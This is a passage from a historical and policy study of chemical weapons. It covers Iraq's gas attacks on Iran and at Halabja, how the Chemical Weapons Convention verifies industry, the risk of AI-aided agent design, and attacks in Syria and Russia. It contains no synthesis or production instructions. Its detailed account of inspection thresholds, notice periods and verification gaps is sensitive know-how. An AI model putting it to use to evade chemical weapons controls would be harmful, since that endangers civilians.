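In February 1986 the Council adopted *Resolution 582 (1986)*, which deplored the use of chemical weapons, along with other violations, but again did not say who had used them. Another UN mission then found that Iraq was using gas more intensively than before, mostly mustard gas with some nerve agent. On 21 March the Council's president at last stated that "Iraqi forces" had used chemical weapons on many occasions. More than two years after Iran's first complaint, the Council still imposed no penalty. Iraq's foreign minister objected that other governments were concentrating on "secondary issues."

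The Council named Iraqi forces again in May 1987, after specialists reported numerous civilian casualties in Iran. The specialists had seen a four-year-old girl in a Tehran hospital less than two hours before she died from mustard gas. A year later, after the worst single attack of the war, the Council returned to vaguer language.

### Halabja

In mid-March 1988 Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters captured most of Halabja, a Kurdish town in northern Iraq. On 16 March Iraqi forces shelled and bombed the town with conventional and incendiary weapons, then attacked it that afternoon with gas, including mustard gas and sarin. Many residents had sheltered in cellars, which gave some protection against explosives but collected the gas, which was heavier than air. A *Washington Post* reporter who arrived days later saw more than a hundred bodies of women, children and elderly men.

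According to The Trench, a Kurdish researcher compiled the names of at least 3,200 residents who died, while the Iranian government put the toll at more than 5,500. Iran's 2002 letter gives a figure of about 5,000.

A week after the attack, a State Department spokesman said that Iraq appeared to have used chemical weapons but that Iran might also have fired chemical shells. The argument against Iran depended on signs of cyanide poisoning among the victims, because American analysts believed that Iraq did not use cyanide agents and that Iran was interested in them. Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical weapons researcher who reviewed the claim for The Trench, points out that a heavy dose of sarin can produce similar outward signs, and that tabun can release hydrogen cyanide as it breaks down.

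Iraqi documents also contradict the American claim. An April 1988 telex from an Iraqi military intelligence office referred to a video of "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja." Iraqi intelligence kept detailed files on Iranian gas attacks, and the Wilson Center's *Part III* found nothing in them that blamed Iran for Halabja. An agency compiling evidence against Iran is unlikely to have left out the most damaging charge.

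The UN Secretary-General sent a medical specialist, but not the munitions and chemical experts who might have traced the weapons. The doctor confirmed that gas had injured many civilians, but he could not establish who had used it. On 9 May, in Resolution 612, the Security Council condemned the continued use of chemical weapons and said it expected "both sides" to refrain in future (vLex, *Iran-Iraq conflict; chemical weapons use condemned in Security Council*). This wording treated the two countries alike, although Iraq had attacked with gas for years and nobody had confirmed a chemical attack by Iran.

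Another UN mission found in July that chemical attacks were becoming more frequent. The Council did not adopt *Security Council resolution 620 (1988)*, in which it noted the growing use of gas against Iranians, until 26 August, when the fighting had stopped. Its condemnation, in the text on the ICRC website, again refers only to use "in the conflict between Iran and Iraq."

According to the Wilson Center's second article, about 100,000 Iranians were exposed to Iraqi chemical weapons during the war, and nearly 30,000 of them were still receiving follow-up treatment more than three decades later. In 1989 an Iranian doctor estimated that cyanide had killed about 500 people, roughly a tenth of all Iranian deaths from chemical weapons, which implies a total of about 5,000 deaths. That total does not include the Kurds killed at Halabja.

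### What other governments knew and supplied

In 1983 American officials had intelligence that Iraq was using chemical weapons "almost daily" against Iranian troops, and a memo that November also reported their use against Kurdish insurgents. The State Department wrote that Iraq had acquired the capability with "the essential assistance of foreign firms." Yet President Reagan's directive on the war, signed that month, dealt with the flow of oil and did not mention chemical weapons. Donald Rumsfeld went to Baghdad as Reagan's envoy in December. According to the detailed notes of his meeting with Saddam Hussein, he did not bring up the subject. He did mention it to the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, as one of several things that made it difficult for the United States to help Iraq.

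American policy became somewhat firmer in March 1984. The State Department stopped a company from shipping 22,000 pounds of phosphorus fluoride, an ingredient of chemical weapons, to Iraq. Two days later it issued a public statement condemning Iraq's use of gas and criticising Iran for seeking to overthrow the Iraqi government. Secretary of State George Shultz then had Rumsfeld reassure the Iraqis that America's wish for better relations was "undiminished," according to *Rumsfeld in Iraq* (2003). In April Reagan ordered plans "to avert an Iraqi collapse," and by the end of November the United States and Iraq had restored diplomatic relations.

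The United States supported Iraq with intelligence and loan programmes, and pressed the Export-Import Bank to finance it. The Soviet Union had resumed arms deliveries in 1982, and the Gulf states gave Iraq large sums of money.

It is uncertain whether Washington could have stopped the gas attacks. The Wilson Center's first article argues that the United States knew far more than it admitted but had little or no influence over Iraq's use of chemical weapons. But a State Department paper of November 1984 claimed that Iraq had stopped using them after an American protest a year earlier and did not resume until February 1984. That suggests some influence, although Iraq may have had less need for gas until the next Iranian offensive. Since the administration did not make its support conditional on an end to the attacks, nobody knows how Iraq would have responded to a serious threat.

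### Why Iraq was not restrained

Iraq had little reason to fear retaliation, because Iran probably could not mount a significant chemical attack until well into 1987. Iranian soldiers were also poorly protected throughout the war. In March 1984 the speaker of Iran's parliament, Hashemi Rafsanjani, claimed that Iran could easily fill artillery shells with toxic chemicals. He was almost certainly exaggerating. Zanders, in The Trench, describes such statements as a weak attempt to deter Iraq, meant mainly to push the Security Council into restraining it.

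Iran's position was still weak in 1988, although it was by then producing some mustard gas. Iraqi missiles could reach Tehran, and there were fears that Iraq had chemical warheads for them. More Iranian gas might therefore have led to chemical attacks on the capital. Iraq had also learned to use gas in its own offensives, sending in infantry in protective suits immediately after the chemical bombardment. Like Ethiopia and China in the 1930s, Iran had no powerful ally willing to retaliate on its behalf.

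Before 1984, Iraq also met no obstacles when it bought chemicals and equipment abroad to make mustard gas, tabun and sarin. The Geneva Protocol did not ban the production of chemical weapons, and much of what Iraq needed had civilian uses too.

Export controls introduced in 1984 came too late to stop Iraq, which had already built its programme with supplies bought on the open market. The new rules were more of an obstacle to Iran, which was just starting. According to an Iraqi intelligence report, Dutch police acting on American information seized about seven tons of Iran-bound material at the port of Rotterdam. Controls that begin after the first violation can leave the violator with the weapon and make it harder for the victim to acquire one.

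### Iran's account of its own restraint

Iran presents its conduct as a moral choice. At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that Iran could have responded in kind but had never chosen to produce or use chemical weapons, because a country should not respond to a crime by repeating it. He also called for holding the governments and companies that had supplied Iraq accountable. The Iranian news site Javan Online published the speech.

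The claim about production conflicts with Iran's disclosures. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, Iran acknowledged a wartime programme, and in 2004 it told the United States it had made 20 tons of sulphur mustard and four tons of nitrogen mustard in 1987 and 1988. It maintained that it had never put the agents into weapons and had destroyed them by 1992. But in 2011 and 2012 Libyan rebels found 517 artillery shells and eight aerial bombs with Persian markings, all filled with mustard gas. Iran had apparently traded these munitions to Libya for sea mines, missiles or both, and Libya reportedly dropped Iranian-made chemical bombs on Chadian forces in 1987.

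The evidence that Iran used gas is less certain. Captured Iraqi files list six Iranian attacks with mustard gas and one with phosgene between April 1987 and May 1988. Iraqi chemists tested a captured shell and found that its mustard gas differed in composition from their own. UN specialists examined mortar rounds from the same capture, found only traces of a related chemical, and were openly sceptical of Iraq's account.

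Michael Eisenstadt, another researcher, takes the files seriously because Iraqi officials wrote them for their own forces, not the public. Zanders replies that even if the reports are true, "a few munitions do not make a warfare capacity." The two positions are compatible, since Iran probably carried out a few small attacks late in the war, but the 24 tons of mustard it admitted making were less than 1 percent of the chemical agents Iraq used.

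For most of the war, Iran gave up very little by rejecting gas, and it gained diplomatically from being the victim. Principle may still have played a part. Prime Minister Musavi announced in December 1987 that Iran was producing chemical weapons but withdrew the statement within days, possibly after a dispute inside the government. But international inaction had weakened the case for restraint. In 1984 a senior UN official who had taken part in the first mission warned that Iran might make chemical weapons if the world did not condemn Iraq.

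### Repairing the ban

By the summer of 1988 the ban on using poison gas was failing by most reasonable tests. Iraq had used gas for years without punishment, Iran had begun to make it, and Libya had apparently used it too. Iraq also stopped denying its use of gas that year, when Aziz acknowledged it but claimed that Iran had used gas first. Saddam repeated this claim to visiting American senators in 1990. It was probably false, since Iraq's own files record no Iranian gas attack before 1983 and nothing stronger than tear gas before April 1987. Still, both men justified Iraq's attacks as retaliation instead of claiming a general right to use gas.

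Governments made little effort to punish Iraq, but they tried to make chemical weapons harder to acquire. In 1985, after the UN had confirmed Iraq's use of gas, some governments formed the Australia Group to coordinate their export controls. The group is an informal arrangement without a treaty and now has 42 member states and the European Union, according to nonproliferation-elearning.eu's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*. Members share information and agree on lists of materials and technologies that each controls under its own laws. This approach suited dual-use chemicals because a government could examine a sale and its buyer without banning the product. But it depended on suppliers' cooperation and did nothing about existing stocks.

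The UN inquiries of 1984 to 1988 also led to a permanent procedure under which the Secretary-General can send investigators at the request of any member state. In January 1989 France hosted a conference in Paris at which 149 states reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol, condemned the use of chemical weapons and called for the early completion of a treaty banning them altogether. Their final declaration expressed concern about recent violations but did not name Iraq.

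Negotiators in Geneva had been working on a treaty banning chemical weapons for years with little success. The United States submitted a draft in 1984, and the talks sped up in the late 1980s because of the gas attacks in the war. They produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Iran joined in 1997 but Iraq did not join while Saddam was in power.

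## How the Chemical Weapons Convention verifies a dual-use industry

The experts at the Washington conference of 1921–22 thought that nobody could restrict the manufacture of poison gas, because industry needed several of the same chemicals. Industry now needs far more of them. Phosgene, one of the main gases of the First World War, is a raw material for plastics. OPCW inspectors therefore have to go inside working factories to check compliance with the ban on possession in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

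### The general purpose criterion

The negotiators defined chemical weapons by their purpose, because a ban on phosgene itself would have closed plastics factories and a fixed list of forbidden chemicals would have encouraged weapon makers to invent unlisted ones. Under the OPCW's official text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, toxic chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention." Even then, the type and quantity have to fit the purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

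A chemical counts as toxic if its action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The treaty also covers the ingredients of these chemicals, which it calls precursors. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity. Law enforcement is also permitted, which is why police may use tear gas.

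Inspectors can check whether the amount of a chemical a government holds fits its stated purpose, though they cannot observe its intent. If a government says it needs a nerve agent to test gas masks, a few kilograms are consistent with that claim, but fifty tonnes are not. This test is weaker for a chemical that industry uses in thousands of tonnes, because a small diversion could look like ordinary variation in output.

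### Schedules and thresholds

Inspectors can't visit every place that handles something toxic, so the treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors check, but not what is illegal. A chlorine bomb, for example, is a chemical weapon even though chlorine is on none of the schedules.

Schedule 1 contains agents with little or no civilian use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. It must make most of its stock at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. A state that sends a Schedule 1 chemical to another member must normally notify the OPCW 30 days in advance. Members later relaxed this rule for medical samples of up to five milligrams of saxitoxin, a natural toxin.

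Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that armies have used as weapons, or that go into weapons, but that industry also uses in large quantities. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms that has since been updated, describes these categories and a further one for factories making other organic (carbon-based) chemicals. Those factories matter because their equipment may be versatile enough to make toxic chemicals too. Stricter declaration rules apply to organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons.

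| Category | Yearly amount a site must declare | Yearly amount that allows inspection | Minimum notice | Longest routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, except under 100 g in a laboratory for research or medicine | Any declared production | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2A, starred chemicals | Over 1 kg | Over 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2A, other chemicals | Over 100 kg | Over 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
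| Schedule 2B | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes in total | Over 200 tonnes in total | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 30 tonnes of one chemical in one plant | Over 200 tonnes of one chemical in one plant | 120 hours | 24 hours |

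The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to production, processing and consumption, and a site qualifies if it exceeded them in any of the past three years or expects to exceed them in the next year. For Schedule 3 and the other organic chemicals, only production counts. A chlorine plant usually falls outside the system because chlorine is neither on a schedule nor organic.

### Inspecting a phosgene plant

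A company that makes 5,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and turns it into plastics on the same site has to report its production, because phosgene is on Schedule 3 of the Convention. In Britain the company reports to a government office, which sends the declaration to the OPCW. The declaration gives the site's owner and location, the building that houses the plant, the plant's main activities and the purpose of the phosgene. The declaration is due within 90 days of the end of the year, and a forecast is due 60 days before each new year.

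The company declares its phosgene output by choosing one of five ranges, here 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. It could raise its output from 2,000 to 9,000 tonnes without changing the entry, and the increase would be more than twice the weight of all the chemical agents that Iraq later declared it had used in the 1980s. Inspectors use the declaration mainly to know where to look, and they have to check the actual quantities on site.

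If the plant made 100 tonnes a year, it would have to declare its production but would not face routine inspections. At 5,000 tonnes it is well above the 200-tonne threshold for inspection, though it may still wait a long time for one. The OPCW uses a computer to pick Schedule 3 sites at random, giving weight to geographical balance and to what it knows about each site. Across these sites and the other organic chemical plants combined, a country need not accept more than three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. The limit is therefore eight inspections a year for a country with 100 such sites and 20 for a country with 1,000, where the average site would wait at least fifty years between visits.

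When the computer picks the plant, the OPCW gives the government at least five days' notice, and the government telephones the company. Usually two to four inspectors arrive. Officials check their equipment and escort them to the site, where a company representative briefs them on its layout, products and safety rules. The inspection itself may last 24 hours, or longer by agreement.

The inspectors concentrate on the phosgene plant. They may examine the stores of raw materials, the pipes, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste treatment. If they want to see another part of the site to clear something up, they have to agree with the government on how much access they get. According to the UK government, they typically ask to visit laboratories, warehouses, disused plants, fire stations and first-aid rooms, the last two presumably because safety equipment and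 medicines offer clues to what the staff handle. They don't operate the machinery themselves.

Inspectors then check the plant's records. In Britain they compare production records with purchases, sales, stocks, waste and losses to see whether the quantities match. If the company made 5,000 tonnes of phosgene but can account for only 4,000, it has to explain the difference. The treaty doesn't guarantee this access at Schedule 3 plants, where inspectors can see records only if they and the government agree that it would help. Inspectors may also take samples to test for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but they do so only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 sites.

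The treaty also sets narrow aims for inspections of Schedule 3 plants. Inspectors must check that a plant's activities match its declaration and that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. Checking that nobody has diverted the declared chemical to weapons is an explicit aim at Schedule 2 plants but not at Schedule 3 plants, although the British guide includes it among the usual objectives of inspections. The system is therefore better at detecting nerve agents at Schedule 3 plants than at tracking every tonne of a declared chemical such as phosgene.

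Small errors in declarations are common, and companies usually correct them the following year. If inspectors cannot reconcile the quantities, or cannot get enough access to rule out Schedule 1 production, they record an "uncertainty." Such findings are very rare and attract attention because they suggest to other members that the country may be violating the treaty. In Britain, the company could also be prosecuted for keeping inadequate records or obstructing the inspectors.

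### Managed access

A company that has nothing to do with weapons may still not want foreign inspectors in its plant. The treaty addresses this through managed access, which lets the inspected side restrict what inspectors see as long as it still demonstrates compliance. The specific rules for Schedule 3 plants do not use the term, but an annex on confidentiality lets states protect sensitive information in all inspections, and the British guide offers managed access to any company under inspection.

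At the phosgene plant, staff could remove unrelated papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit the number of inspectors who enter a sensitive area. They could also let the inspectors choose one filing cabinet or building from several, so that the company cannot steer them towards a harmless one but still keeps most of its secrets. The guide advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use would arouse suspicion.

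Confidentiality rules also apply to what inspectors learn. Inspectors may request only the information they need for their task, and they sign secrecy agreements that remain in force for five years after they leave the OPCW. The company can comment on the draft report. In Britain, officials check that inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives before they leave, and disclosing the information without authorisation is a crime.

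These measures reduce the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified, in which an inspection good enough to tell military from civilian use also reveals too much about everything else. Managed access works because the inspectors' main question is narrow. A chemical test can show whether a sample contains sarin without showing how the company makes its plastics. An inspector looking for a hacking tool would probably have to examine the code, which may be what its owner wants to keep secret.

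Routine inspections also depend on money and staff. The OPCW's revised budget for 2027 provides for 241 industry inspections worldwide. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero called this a return to an earlier level. Britain receives about ten inspections a year. In its experience, inspectors return to a Schedule 1 site every two or three years and to a Schedule 2 site every three or four.

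### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, and a government with a secret weapons factory will not declare it. Any member can therefore demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The requesting member must tell the OPCW's Director-General and the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, which site it wants inspected, what violation it suspects and what information the suspicion is based on. The accused government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.

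The Council can stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. It must do so within 12 hours, with the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. This makes it difficult for a government to protect an ally, unlike in the UN Security Council, where a single permanent member can block action.

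The accused government can also gain time by disputing the boundary of the inspection site, and it need not let the inspectors in until 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Including the 12 hours' notice, it has up to five days before they enter the site. Meanwhile, the inspectors can monitor the exits and check departing vehicles, but they may not search staff or private cars. That restriction is tolerable when they are looking for tonnes of gas or a production line, but a person could walk out with a copy of a computer program.

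Once inside, inspectors have up to 84 hours. The government may cover equipment and restrict access to protect national security, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion by other means. It may not use these measures to hide a violation.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the British guide, although Britain and some others have rehearsed them with the OPCW. The treaty's terms suggest possible reasons. An accuser might have to reveal secret intelligence to justify its request. If a guilty government used the five days to clean up and the inspectors found nothing, their report would help that government. The Council would also examine whether the accuser had abused its rights and might consider making it pay part of the cost. The accused could also respond by requesting a challenge inspection of the accuser.

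The threat of an inspection may deter governments from hiding weapons, so that nobody needs to request one. But the threat works only if they believe somebody would make a request, and this becomes less believable the longer suspicions go by without a request.

### The destruction of declared stocks

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and 417,833 munitions, containers and other items. On 7 July 2023 the OPCW certified that they had destroyed all of these, according to nonproliferation-elearning.eu. The declared agents weighed somewhat less than all the gas that armies used in the First World War. The treaty took effect in 1997 and set a ten-year deadline for destruction, so the work finished about sixteen years late.

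Verifying this destruction was easier than monitoring industry because a declared stockpile had no civilian purpose, so inspectors did not have to separate lawful from unlawful uses. They could count the weapons and watch the storage sites with instruments and visits. Governments could move the weapons only to a destruction facility, where inspectors verified their destruction.

Governments gave up chemical weapons they already had and let outsiders check, which is better evidence for the norm than official denials are. It is less clear how much they sacrificed, since some may have concluded that the weapons had little military value left, or that ageing stocks were dangerous and expensive to keep.

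The figure of 72,304 tonnes also covers only what governments declared. Inspectors can certify that a government has destroyed every bomb on its list without knowing whether the list was complete. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that in May 2026 the OPCW, with the new Syrian government's help, discovered a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons in Syria. Syria had been a member since 2013, and no other member had used a challenge inspection to look for hidden weapons there.

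States outside the treaty have made no declarations. The treaty has 193 parties, but Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed it by October 2024, according to Defense News' *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024). Israel has signed but not ratified it.

### Chemicals that are on no list

The schedules can list only chemicals that somebody has already thought of. The general purpose criterion covers the rest in law, but it doesn't help inspectors find them. Sampling has the same weakness, since inspectors test for scheduled chemicals. Under managed access, the inspected side can limit the analysis to checking for those chemicals or their breakdown products. This limit is meant to protect trade secrets, but it could also cause the test to miss a new poison.

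Novichok nerve agents show both the strength and the weakness of this system. Soviet chemists developed them during the Cold War, but members did not add them to Schedule 1 until June 2020, more than two years after an attacker used one in England. The agent used in the attack was already a chemical weapon because nobody had a lawful purpose for using it, but no factory had been required to declare it as a scheduled chemical.

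Members can add chemicals to the schedules without renegotiating the treaty. If nobody objects to a proposal, the deadlines add up to about a year. A single objection sends the proposal to the full conference of members. In either case, somebody first has to know that the chemical exists, and publishing its identity to control it may also draw attention to it.

Inspections of other organic chemical plants partly make up for this, because they are based on what a plant's equipment could make. But the thresholds are high. Iraq said it used 140 tonnes of tabun during its entire war with Iran. A plant that made that much of an unlisted chemical in a year, and no other organic chemicals, would still fall below the 200-tonne threshold for inspection.

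Artificial intelligence could widen the gap. In 2022 researchers reported that a drug-design model had generated designs for 40,000 potentially toxic substances in six hours. Stickings (2024) called this result alarming in *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons*. The researchers did not make the substances, so the number measures how quickly a computer can generate candidates but gives little indication of how many would work as weapons. Anyone who wanted to use one would still need the materials, equipment and skill to produce, test and deliver it.

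Most attackers also don't need new molecules. Iraq fought its war with agents that chemists had known since before 1940. A new agent is most useful to a government that belongs to the treaty and wants to avoid detection. A terrorist group would gain more from help with an existing agent. Hong Li of the OPCW raised this concern in October 2024, when he said that chatbots might make instructions easier to obtain. He also warned that agricultural drones with tanks and sprayers could be easy to adapt for chemical attacks.

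Other officials have been more emphatic. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, called AI a "high risk" in June 2024 and said that nobody could neutralise its dangers completely. At a London conference in October 2026, the American defence official Cassandra Simmons-Brown said that AI, automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones were "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to chemical weapons, according to the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*. Neither official cited an actual chemical weapon designed or made with AI. The 2022 experiment supports the narrower claim that software can speed up the search for candidates.

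### The OPCW's response to AI

The OPCW has so far responded mainly by studying the problem. In October 2024 it and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat, and on 1 January 2025 it set up a temporary working group (OPCW, 2025). The group had 15 experts, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), which campaigns on existential risks from AI. The group met in Shanghai that June, at a centre for AI cooperation between China and the other BRICS countries, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025).

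The group considered AI both as a threat and as a tool. Slides from the OPCW (2026) show that its questions included what AI newly makes possible, how to recognise misuse and how the OPCW could use AI in its own work. One of its four subgroups dealt with predicting, synthesising and producing chemicals. The others covered data quality and protection, combining data from different sources, and simulation and training. The OPCW also launched an AI Research Challenge.

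The OPCW published the working group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 3 March 2026 and promoted it as a "landmark" a week later. The scientific advisers who produced it can recommend changes, but only the member states can alter the schedules, the thresholds or the inspectors' powers.

In November 2026 Britain was still urging members to prepare for such changes. It proposed a "substantial reform" of verification at the treaty's next review conference, in 2028, and said the OPCW should anticipate new technology instead of reacting to it. The Executive Council had meanwhile agreed to strengthen the OPCW's ability to analyse toxins of biological origin. Better laboratories would help investigators identify an unfamiliar poison after an attack, and the general purpose criterion already lets them treat it as a chemical weapon. To find the poison before an attack, inspectors would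 need to know which plant, laboratory or supplier to look at, since the computer used to design the molecule could be anywhere.

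## Chemical attacks since 2013: Syria and Russia

### The red line and Ghouta

On 20 August 2012, in the second year of Syria's civil war, President Obama called the movement or use of chemical weapons there "a red line" that would change his calculations about intervening. This threat of punishment was vague, since he did not say what he would do or how much gas would prompt him to act. Over the next year there were several small attacks, and the United States did not respond with air strikes.

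On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that four simultaneous strikes with at least ten rockets killed more than 1,400 people. The Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* cites an American intelligence figure of more than 1,000 deaths. The Syrian government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels. A UN team already in Damascus confirmed that sarin was used but, like the specialists who went to Iran in 1984, had no authority to say who had used it.

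The United States, Britain and France prepared to bomb Syria. The British parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for approval he seemed unlikely to get. Before Congress could vote, Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, and within two weeks the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council had both ordered the elimination of its programme.

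Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. That is roughly half of what Iraq said it had used in its war with Iran. Ships carried the chemicals out of Syria in 2014 for destruction. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

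Obama's first threat did not prevent a massacre, but his second, made with warships in position, got Syria to give up more of its chemical weapons than bombing could have destroyed. Missiles can destroy a depot, but they may scatter its contents, and they don't produce a list of what else Syria has. However, the agreement covered only what Syria chose to declare, and it did nothing about chlorine, which Syria could lawfully keep for civilian use.

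### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

By the spring of 2014 government helicopters were dropping cylinders of chlorine on rebel-held towns. Chlorine kills far fewer people than sarin, but it is cheap, and like the gas at Halabja it collects in cellars. Sarin was also used again. On 4 April 2017 an air attack with sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it said the aircraft had flown from.

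A year later, on 7 April 2018, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, one of the Ghouta suburbs. This time the United States, Britain and France together fired about a hundred missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme.

In 2019, Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin published a count of 336 chemical attacks in Syria. They attributed about 98 per cent to the Syrian government and the rest to the Islamic State. About nine in ten, or some 300, came after Ghouta and the threatened strike. None of these later attacks killed nearly as many people as Ghouta did.

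The strikes have a somewhat better record than the threat. Chlorine attacks continued for a year after the 2017 strike, but investigators have confirmed no sarin use since that strike. After the 2018 strikes, reports of chemical attacks nearly stopped. The best-known later allegation is from May 2019, and in December 2025 the OPCW was still asking Syria for information about the device involved.

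The drop in chemical attacks after the 2018 missile strikes may reflect the heavier punishment, the government's victory around Damascus, or both. The strikes and the victory came within days of each other, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. The rebels in Douma surrendered almost immediately after the chemical attack there, and the government soon held all the suburbs of Damascus. Chlorine had been useful for driving fighters and civilians out of besieged districts, and by the summer of 2018 few such districts were left.

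### Attribution without the Security Council

In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's vote, created a joint UN–OPCW body to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2016 the body blamed both the Syrian government and the Islamic State, and in October 2017 it held the government responsible for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate that autumn, and the investigation ended.

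Other governments then moved the task to a forum where Russia had no veto. On 27 June 2018 a special conference of CWC members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify the perpetrators itself. The OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3 on Addressing the Threat* (2026) describes two stages of this work. A fact-finding mission first determines whether anyone used a toxic chemical as a weapon. If use is established or likely, and the old joint body did not report on the case, the Investigation and Identification Team tries to establish who did it. The team pursues competing hypotheses and asks whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe one of them, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

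The team's fifth report, published in January 2026, concerns an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. It concludes that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder between 7 pm and 7.40 pm, which struck a system of caves in a nearby valley. The finding is specific, but it came more than nine years after the attack and a year after the government responsible had fallen. Kafr Zeita was only the seventh incident for which the team had named a perpetrator.

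Still, its findings had consequences that Russia could not block. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights, including its vote. No member had received this penalty before. It was mild for the use of chemical weapons, but the Security Council had never imposed even a mild penalty on Iraq for its gas attacks.

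### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors access that he had refused. In February 2025 the OPCW's director-general brought a member of the identification team to Damascus, the first from that team to enter Syria. Former weapons scientists gave interviews that supported inspectors' long-held suspicion that Syria had never declared its whole programme. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved.

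Searching the sites is slow and dangerous. Inspectors found traces of chemical warfare agents in decaying barrels under the soil. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. According to the Syrian government, mines and Israeli air strikes have also hindered the search. The OPCW withdrew its staff on 17 March 2026 because the region had become too dangerous.

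A team returned in May and made the largest discovery so far. At several undeclared sites on the northern coast and in central Syria, it found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's representative at the OPCW, said the find included more than 70 munitions and ingredients for sarin. Some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

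In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used to make nerve agents and empty munitions to its declaration. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. At a Security Council meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the United States said that the bombs awaiting destruction were empty and similar to the kind used at Khan Shaykhun.

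The restored rights are a reward for cooperation, not proof that Syria has disarmed. Inspectors have raised 26 problems with its declaration since 2014 and have settled seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of agents and munitions. In early November 2026 another team found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Katoub told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he doubts Syria will ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration," although his government wants a timetable for ending the special measures against it.

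The inspectors' record in Syria is therefore mixed. For a decade they correctly reported that the declaration was incomplete, based on gaps and contradictions in what Syria told them. But they could not find the missing weapons until a government that wanted them found came to power. Russia accused the OPCW throughout that decade of dragging out the matter for political reasons, and in January 2026 was still alleging fabricated evidence and "mock witnesses," according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. After the May discovery, its delegate told the Council that the OPCW's supporters should "cool their ardour." Yet Russia later praised the new Syrian government, which had helped find the weapons, for cooperating with the OPCW, and welcomed the decision to restore Syria's rights.

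Syria says it has detained 18 suspects, including senior officers, and is preparing a first court hearing. Fair trials could do more to punish the attacks than the missiles did, by holding individuals responsible.

### The Salisbury and Navalny poisonings

Russia poses a harder problem than Syria did. It can veto any action by the Security Council, and its nuclear weapons make a punitive air strike unthinkable.

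In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury after exposure to a Novichok nerve agent. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby and had no connection with them, died that summer after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain holds Russian operatives responsible and says they endangered thousands of people, but Russia denies responsibility.

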